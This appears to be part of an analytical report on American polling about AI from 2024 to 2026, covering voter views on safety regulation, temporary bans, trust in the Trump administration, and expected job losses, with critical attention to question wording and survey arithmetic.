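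AIPI also asked whether Trump should put keeping Americans safe from AI ahead of keeping the country ahead of China. Respondents favored safety by 15 points, and 48% of both Biden's and Trump's voters chose it. Support was much weaker than the 75% in June, probably because the question no longer equated staying ahead of China with moving "as fast as possible". When the choice was between secure models that protected against China and less secure ones that might protect free speech, respondents preferred security by 43 points. Many voters evidently worried about both China and AI, so their answers depended on which concerns they had to choose between.

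### How much AI counted in the vote

Fortune's July article described AI as a popular topic of conversation but not yet a top concern for voters. Trump mentioned AI once in his 92-minute convention speech, when he talked about how much electricity it would need.

Few polls ranked AI against other issues. The best available evidence is an Axios and Morning Consult survey from autumn 2023, in which regulating AI came 11th of 15 priorities and 27% called it a top priority (Benton Institute's *AI Regulation is Not a Priority for Americans*). However, that survey took place about a year before the election and asked about priorities for government, not reasons for choosing a candidate. In September, Gallup (2024) asked registered voters about 22 issues likely to come up in the campaign, and the economy ranked first, with 52% calling it extremely important to their vote. In October, Gallup (2024)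 asked people who planned to vote to name the deciding issue in their own words, and 21% said the economy.

This contrasts sharply with what people said about AI when pollsters raised it. In AIPI's January poll, 76% preferred a candidate who supported regulating AI to one who would not regulate it. Those voters were comparing two hypothetical candidates who differed only on this issue.

AI may have become more important to voters since then. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reported that AI was a bigger election issue than guns, climate change or abortion in 2026 polling by Blue Rose Research. In Jain's survey from the same year, however, very few voters put AI among their top two issues. The two results could both be right, because an issue can rank above several others and still fall well below the cost of living.

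### Between the election and the inauguration

Pollsters asked very little in November and December 2024 about what people expected Trump to do on AI. The only national poll that came close was on another subject. Morning Consult surveyed 4,005 adults on 21–24 November for TechNet, an industry group, and Axios (2024) published the results in mid-December. Three in five thought AI would help the country compete with others. Three proposals each had 62% support: banning exports of AI products to hostile countries, having AI companies help government workers learn to use AI, and having companies and government work together on "responsible AI development". Since such different proposals got the same support, some respondents were probably agreeing with whatever sounded sensible.

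The export figure is more credible than the others because AIPI, whose interests are quite different from TechNet's, got almost the same result. In its June poll, 63% said exporting powerful AI models to potential adversaries should be illegal. It found 63% again in January 2025, after respondents had read arguments on both sides.

People writing about the incoming administration had few new polls to cite, so they used older ones. On 6 December, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights urged Trump, in *Trump Should Keep His New AI and Crypto Czar, David Sacks, Accountable* (2024), to keep the parts of Biden's order that fitted his own stated goals. It cited "a recent poll" by AIPI in which 80% of voters preferred mandatory safety measures for the most advanced models, with a government board certifying them before release.

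NYU Stern's figure comes from a poll that was six months old, so it doesn't measure how voters reacted to Trump's victory. AIPI's *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation* dates the interviews to 1–5 June but doesn't give a year. Respondents ranked priorities from the Senate's AI road map, which Robertson (2024) covered in *Voters like the Senate's AI 'road map,' with an asterisk* on 13 June 2024, which places the interviews in 2024. They therefore took place before the Republican platform and before Kamala Harris replaced Biden as the Democratic candidate.

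AIPI said it had forced voters to choose between four approaches, from pausing AI altogether to letting companies develop it freely. But the 80% and the 24% it reported as preferring that companies regulate themselves add up to 104%, so they can't both be shares of a single choice. AIPI may have had respondents compare the approaches in pairs, as it did in its next poll on the question.

That poll is the nearest later reading, and it falls outside 2024. AIPI ran it for Transformer, a publication about AI, on 19–21 January 2025, interviewing 1,228 people online. Trump took office and revoked Biden's order on the second day. AIPI's *AIPI Toplines* gives the full wording of three comparisons:

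| Choice offered in January 2025 | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety mandates or no regulation | 73% | 7% | 20% |
| Safety mandates or a ban | 58% | 20% | 22% |
| A ban or no regulation | 48% | 18% | 34% |

The January poll described the mandates much as June's did, with the same certifying board and the same extreme risks. But the change from 80% to 73% doesn't necessarily mean support fell, because the two polls may have compared the mandates with different alternatives, and a fifth of January's respondents chose "not sure".

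Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* presented the ban result as a preference for halting AI development entirely over letting it proceed unchecked. AIPI had asked only about a temporary ban on building systems larger than existing ones, until research showed they would be safe. Before answering, respondents had also read about Chinese theft of AI and terrorists using it for biological attacks, which probably reduced support for no regulation.

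Among both Democrats and Republicans, 74% supported mandates over no regulation. They differed more over the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body that set voluntary safety standards. Among Democrats, 63% wanted Congress to establish it permanently in law, compared with 48% of Republicans.

### What later polls found

Like AIPI's polls, a 2025 Gallup survey found support for caution. Gallup asked people whether they would rather maintain rules for AI safety and data security or develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. About 80% chose the rules, including 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans, while 9% chose speed and 11% were unsure. But 79% of Americans also said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Much of the public wants both safety rules and a lead over other countries, which a forced choice between rules and speed hides.

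A Fox News poll run jointly by a Democratic and a Republican firm asked a similar question on 12–15 December 2025 of 1,001 registered voters, drawn at random from a national voter file. Eight in ten favoured careful development and two in ten preferred moving rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). AIPI's 75% in June 2024 therefore looks like a reasonable measure of how people answer this type of question, whatever one thinks of its wording. In May 2026 Fox News found that voters put protecting the public interest ahead of innovation by 80% to 19% (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

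AIPI repeated its comparisons in June 2026 with 1,007 likely voters, who preferred a temporary ban to no regulation by 63% to 17% (AIPI's *The AI Safety Majority*). Support for the ban was 15 points higher than in January 2025. Most of the increase seems to come from people who had been undecided, since the "no regulation" share barely changed. Among those who took a side, support for the ban rose from 73% to 79%.

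Support for regulating AI did not always come with trust in Trump to do it. In the December 2025 Fox News poll, 11% thought the president should regulate AI, compared with 28% for the tech industry itself, 26% for state governments and 24% for Congress. That same week, Morning Consult polled 1,800 registered voters for the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies. About 36% trusted the Trump administration a great deal or a fair amount to regulate AI in a way that protects the public, while 55% trusted it not a lot or not at all.

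The order of the questions reflects the sponsor's interest. In Tech Oversight's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), respondents answered the trust question just after questions on whether tech companies had too much influence in Washington, whether the administration was too close to "Big Tech", and who benefited most from the president's AI policies. That order probably lowered trust somewhat. Still, 44% of the sample had voted for Trump, so at least a sixth of his voters must have declined to say they trusted his administration on AI.

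By the spring of 2026 the White House was considering safety reviews of new AI models before release, which resembled the government oversight that Trump had campaigned against. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, had YouGov ask 1,000 people about the idea on 7 May. *Americans Want the White House to Safety Test AI* reports that 82% supported it and 4% opposed it. Support was higher among Trump's voters (90%) than Harris's (79%). The two groups were equally supportive when YouGov asked about testing for national security and family well-being without calling it a White House policy.

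In July 2024, 43% of Republicans had wanted to repeal an AI order identified as Biden's. The two policies differ, so the polls don't prove that Republicans changed their minds about safety rules. Part of the contrast is probably due to whose policy it was, just as naming the politicians on each side of SB 1047 had lowered Democrats' support for that bill. The effect is modest compared with the overall approval, since nearly four in five Harris voters backed Trump's proposal.

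POLITICO's *Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* (2026) also found that only 13% of Trump's voters wanted the federal government to stay out and let the market decide, while about three in four wanted strict regulations or broad principles for companies. The draft order on vetting was still changing when the Institute for Family Studies released its poll. Mitchell (2026), in *Voters Overwhelmingly Support White House Draft Executive Order*, reported that the reviews might apply only to companies seeking government contracts, and might even be optional for them.

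## What Americans expected AI to do to jobs

Polls about AI's effect on jobs have given steadier results than polls about SB 1047, where support depended heavily on how the bill was described. In a Gallup survey published in early 2018, almost five years before ChatGPT came out, 73% of Americans expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it created, but 79% said AI had had a positive effect on their lives so far, according to The Star's *Artificial intelligence sparks hope* (2018).

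Gallup (2024) interviewed 5,835 adults from 29 April to 6 May for its annual survey with Bentley University, published that August. It found that 75% thought AI would reduce the total number of U.S. jobs over the next ten years, the same share as in 2023. The share who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% to 31% over the same period.

### Less harm, but no more jobs

These results are compatible because one question was about the harm and good that AI does now, across all its uses, and the other was about employment over the next decade. Someone can find AI useful today and still expect it to replace cashiers. Among those who thought AI did more good than harm, 59% expected fewer jobs, compared with 88% of those who thought it did more harm than good.

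A rough calculation shows how little the jobs forecast should have moved. According to Gallup's *Americans Express Real Concerns About Artificial Intelligence*, 56% of adults thought AI did equal amounts of harm and good, and 13% thought it did more good. For the total to reach 75%, about 72% of the middle group must have expected fewer jobs:

0.31 × 88 + 0.56 × 72 + 0.13 × 59 ≈ 75.

If everyone who left the "more harm" group had joined the middle and adopted its views on jobs, the share expecting fewer jobs would have fallen by only 0.09 × (88 − 72) ≈ 1.4 points. Gallup's margin of error was ±1.8 points in 2023 and ±2.1 in 2024, so the survey couldn't have reliably detected a change that small.

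Most of the improvement in attitudes toward AI between 2023 and 2024 came from people over 30. The share who said AI does more harm than good fell furthest among those aged 45 to 59, from 47% to 34%. Among adults under 30, who were already less negative than average, it fell only from 30% to 27%. In both years, about 77% of adults had little or no trust in businesses to use AI responsibly. This may have helped keep people pessimistic about jobs, since businesses decide whether to replace workers.

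### The public and the experts

McClain and colleagues report that in Pew's August 2024 survey, 64% of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, 5% expected more, 14% expected little difference and 16% weren't sure. The share expecting losses was smaller than in Gallup's poll, which asked about the next ten years, possibly because some of Pew's respondents answered "not sure". Of those who made a prediction, 77% expected fewer jobs.

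The AI experts in Pew's companion survey were more divided than the public, with 39% expecting fewer jobs, 19% expecting more and a third expecting little difference. A quarter of the experts were extremely or very concerned about job loss, compared with 56% of the public.

Their answers about particular occupations complicate this picture:

| Expect fewer jobs for | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
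| Cashiers | 73% | 73% |
| Journalists | 59% | 60% |
| Truck drivers | 33% | 62% |
| Lawyers | 23% | 38% |
| Teachers | 43% | 31% |

The experts were nearly twice as likely as the public to expect job losses among truck drivers, probably because many of them rated AI's driving highly. About half (51%) thought AI would already do better than people who drive others for a living, compared with 19% of the public.

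A more likely explanation for the experts' relative calm is that they expected AI to create other jobs or help people do the ones they have. Among them, 73% thought it would have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 23% of the public. But 76% of the experts also expected to benefit from AI personally, and people who make a living from a technology may be too optimistic about its effect on other people's jobs. Not all of the experts were optimistic; one told Pew's interviewers that AI was creating maybe 10 jobs for every 1,000 it took away.

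### The country's jobs and one's own

Americans were less likely to expect AI to reduce their own job opportunities than to expect it to reduce jobs nationally. *U.S. Workers Are More Worried Than Hopeful About Future AI Use* (Lin and Parker, 2025) reports a Pew survey of 5,273 employed adults from 7–13 October 2024. It found that 32% thought AI in the workplace would lead to fewer job opportunities for them in the long run, 31% expected little difference, 6% expected more opportunities and 13% weren't sure. The 32% was half the share of adults who had predicted fewer jobs for the country two months earlier.

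The remaining 17% had not heard of AI use in the workplace, so Pew did not ask them the question but kept them in the percentages. Leaving them out raises the 32% to about 39%, still far below the national forecast.

That adjustment matters more when comparing groups. Among lower-income workers, 37% expected fewer opportunities, compared with 26% of upper-income workers. But 26% of the lower-income group had never heard of workplace AI, compared with 8% of the upper-income group, so the gap is wider among those who answered the question, at about 50% to 28%. Workers who did at least some of their work with AI were also more likely than other workers to expect fewer opportunities (42% to 30%), but here excluding people who hadn't heard of workplace AI narrows the gap to about four points.

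Pew also found that 52% of workers were worried about how AI might be used in the workplace. So at least 20% of workers were worried but didn't expect fewer opportunities for themselves. They might have been worried for their colleagues, or about things other than job loss, such as a boss using AI to monitor them.

Having fewer opportunities is also milder than losing a job. Quinnipiac University, which polls by calling random phone numbers, has asked workers about the harsher outcome. The trend tables in Quinnipiac University (2026) allow a comparison with its question about the country:

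| Poll published | Adults expecting AI to decrease job opportunities | Workers concerned that AI may make their job obsolete |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | not asked | 24% |
| April 2025 | 56% | 21% |
| March 2026 | 70% | 30% |

Tamilla Triantoro, a professor at Quinnipiac University's business school, called this gap the "Workforce Paradox" in the university's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). But expecting fewer jobs overall is consistent with expecting to keep one's own. If AI eliminated one job in ten, everyone who had predicted fewer jobs would be right, and nine workers in ten would still have theirs. Some people may still be underestimating their own risk. Triantoro suggested this in the university's 2026 report of the same title, writing that people seem more willing to predict a tougher market than to picture themselves losing out.

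In the 2026 poll, 71% of white-collar workers and 73% of blue-collar workers expected fewer opportunities, about the same as adults overall, so comparing all adults with workers doesn't explain the gap either.

### Why young adults stood out in one survey

Gallup and Telescope surveyed 3,975 adults from 26 November to 4 December 2024. They found that 78% of young adults believed AI would harm job opportunities in the next five years, compared with 45% of people aged 65 and over. But in August, Pew had found almost no difference between the youngest and oldest adults, with 61% of those under 30 and 58% of those 65 and over expecting fewer jobs, according to the age breakdown in Park.

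Opinion is unlikely to have split so sharply in three months, and the questions differed in a way that would matter to young people. "Job opportunities" over five years brings to mind looking for a first or better job, which many people in their twenties are doing or about to do. The number of jobs in the whole country over 20 years is less immediate to them.

Gallup's results support this explanation. *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that in 2025, 62% of adults aged 18 to 29 expected AI to reduce the number of U.S. jobs over ten years. That is 16 points below the Telescope figure, even though both surveys used the Gallup Panel and young adults were becoming more negative about AI.

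The Telescope release described younger adults as more negative about AI than older adults, "especially regarding jobs". Pew's August data suggest that this was true only of some topics. In that data, 39% of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 59% of those 65 and over.

### Who should deal with job losses

Gallup and Telescope also asked whether government, businesses or both equally should be responsible for reducing AI's potential harms. The release gives the share who held government at least partly responsible for each harm, and Axios' *Nearly all Americans use AI, though most dislike it, poll shows* (2025) adds a figure for false information that the release leaves out. Subtracting the "both equally" share from the total for government leaves those who thought government should take the lead:

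| Potential harm | Mainly government | Both equally | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security threats | 62% | 34% | 4% |
| False information | 20% | 68% | 12% |
| Violations of data privacy | 19% | 63% | 18% |
| Unauthorised use of a person's likeness | 19% | 62% | 19% |
| Job losses | 16% | 52% | 32% |

People in the last column presumably held businesses mainly responsible. The figure in that column is highest for job losses, so this harm, which most Americans expected, was also the one they were least inclined to assign to government. They may have felt that a company that replaces its workers with AI should deal with the consequences.

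Even so, 68% wanted government to be at least partly responsible for dealing with job losses, and Gallup found broad agreement between the parties on government's role. Ellyn Maese, a Gallup researcher, told Axios that the public was telling government and business to "work together to solve these problems", which may read too much into the results. "Both equally" is an easy choice for someone with no firm view, much like the middle options in AIPI's polls, and it leaves open whether government and business should retrain workers, compensate them or limit automation. The result also suits Telescope, which has a stake in the subject.

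### The forecasts since 2024

The improvement in mood that Gallup and Bentley found in 2024 didn't last:

| Bentley-Gallup survey | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will reduce U.S. jobs within ten years | 75% | 75% | 73% | 79% |
| AI does more harm than good, all adults | 40% | 31% | 31% | 39% |
| AI does more harm than good, ages 18–29 | 30% | 27% | 36% | 47% |

Young adults became more negative about AI earlier than the rest of the public. The share of them who answered "more harm" rose nine points in 2025 while the national share stayed at 31%, so older adults must have become slightly less negative that year. Adults under 30 had been less negative than average, but by 2026 they were more negative.

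The share of 18- to 29-year-olds who expected AI to reduce jobs rose from 62% in 2025 to 75% in 2026, while the share who expected it to increase jobs fell from 14% to 5%. Among people aged 45 to 59, the share expecting fewer jobs reached 84%. Semafor reported that only 6% of all adults expected AI to add jobs.

Other pollsters found the same trend. When Pew repeated its 20-year question in June 2026, 71% of adults expected fewer jobs, up from 64% in August 2024. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 61% to 73%. Quinnipiac found a larger increase of 14 points in less than a year. The size of the increase is uncertain because the polls used different wording and methods, but three separate series are unlikely to have risen together by chance.

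Job figures so far neither clearly support nor clearly contradict these forecasts. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected a gain of 90,000, and unemployment fell to 4%, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Unemployment can fall while jobs disappear because people who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed. PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reported that the Labor Department also took 78,000 jobs off its earlier figures for September and October.

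A weak job market in one autumn could have many causes, and payroll totals don't separate jobs lost to AI from other losses. Counting the layoffs that companies attribute to AI would help only a little. Companies can blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and the count would miss jobs they never advertised because AI was doing the work.

Predictions of "fewer jobs" are hard to check because some respondents may have meant fewer than before, and others fewer than there would have been without AI. If AI eliminated two million jobs while the rest of the economy added three million, only the second prediction would be correct. It is also too early to judge the forecasts. The Telescope survey's five-year forecast runs until the end of 2029, the ten years in Gallup's 2024 question until 2034, and Pew's 20 years until 2044.
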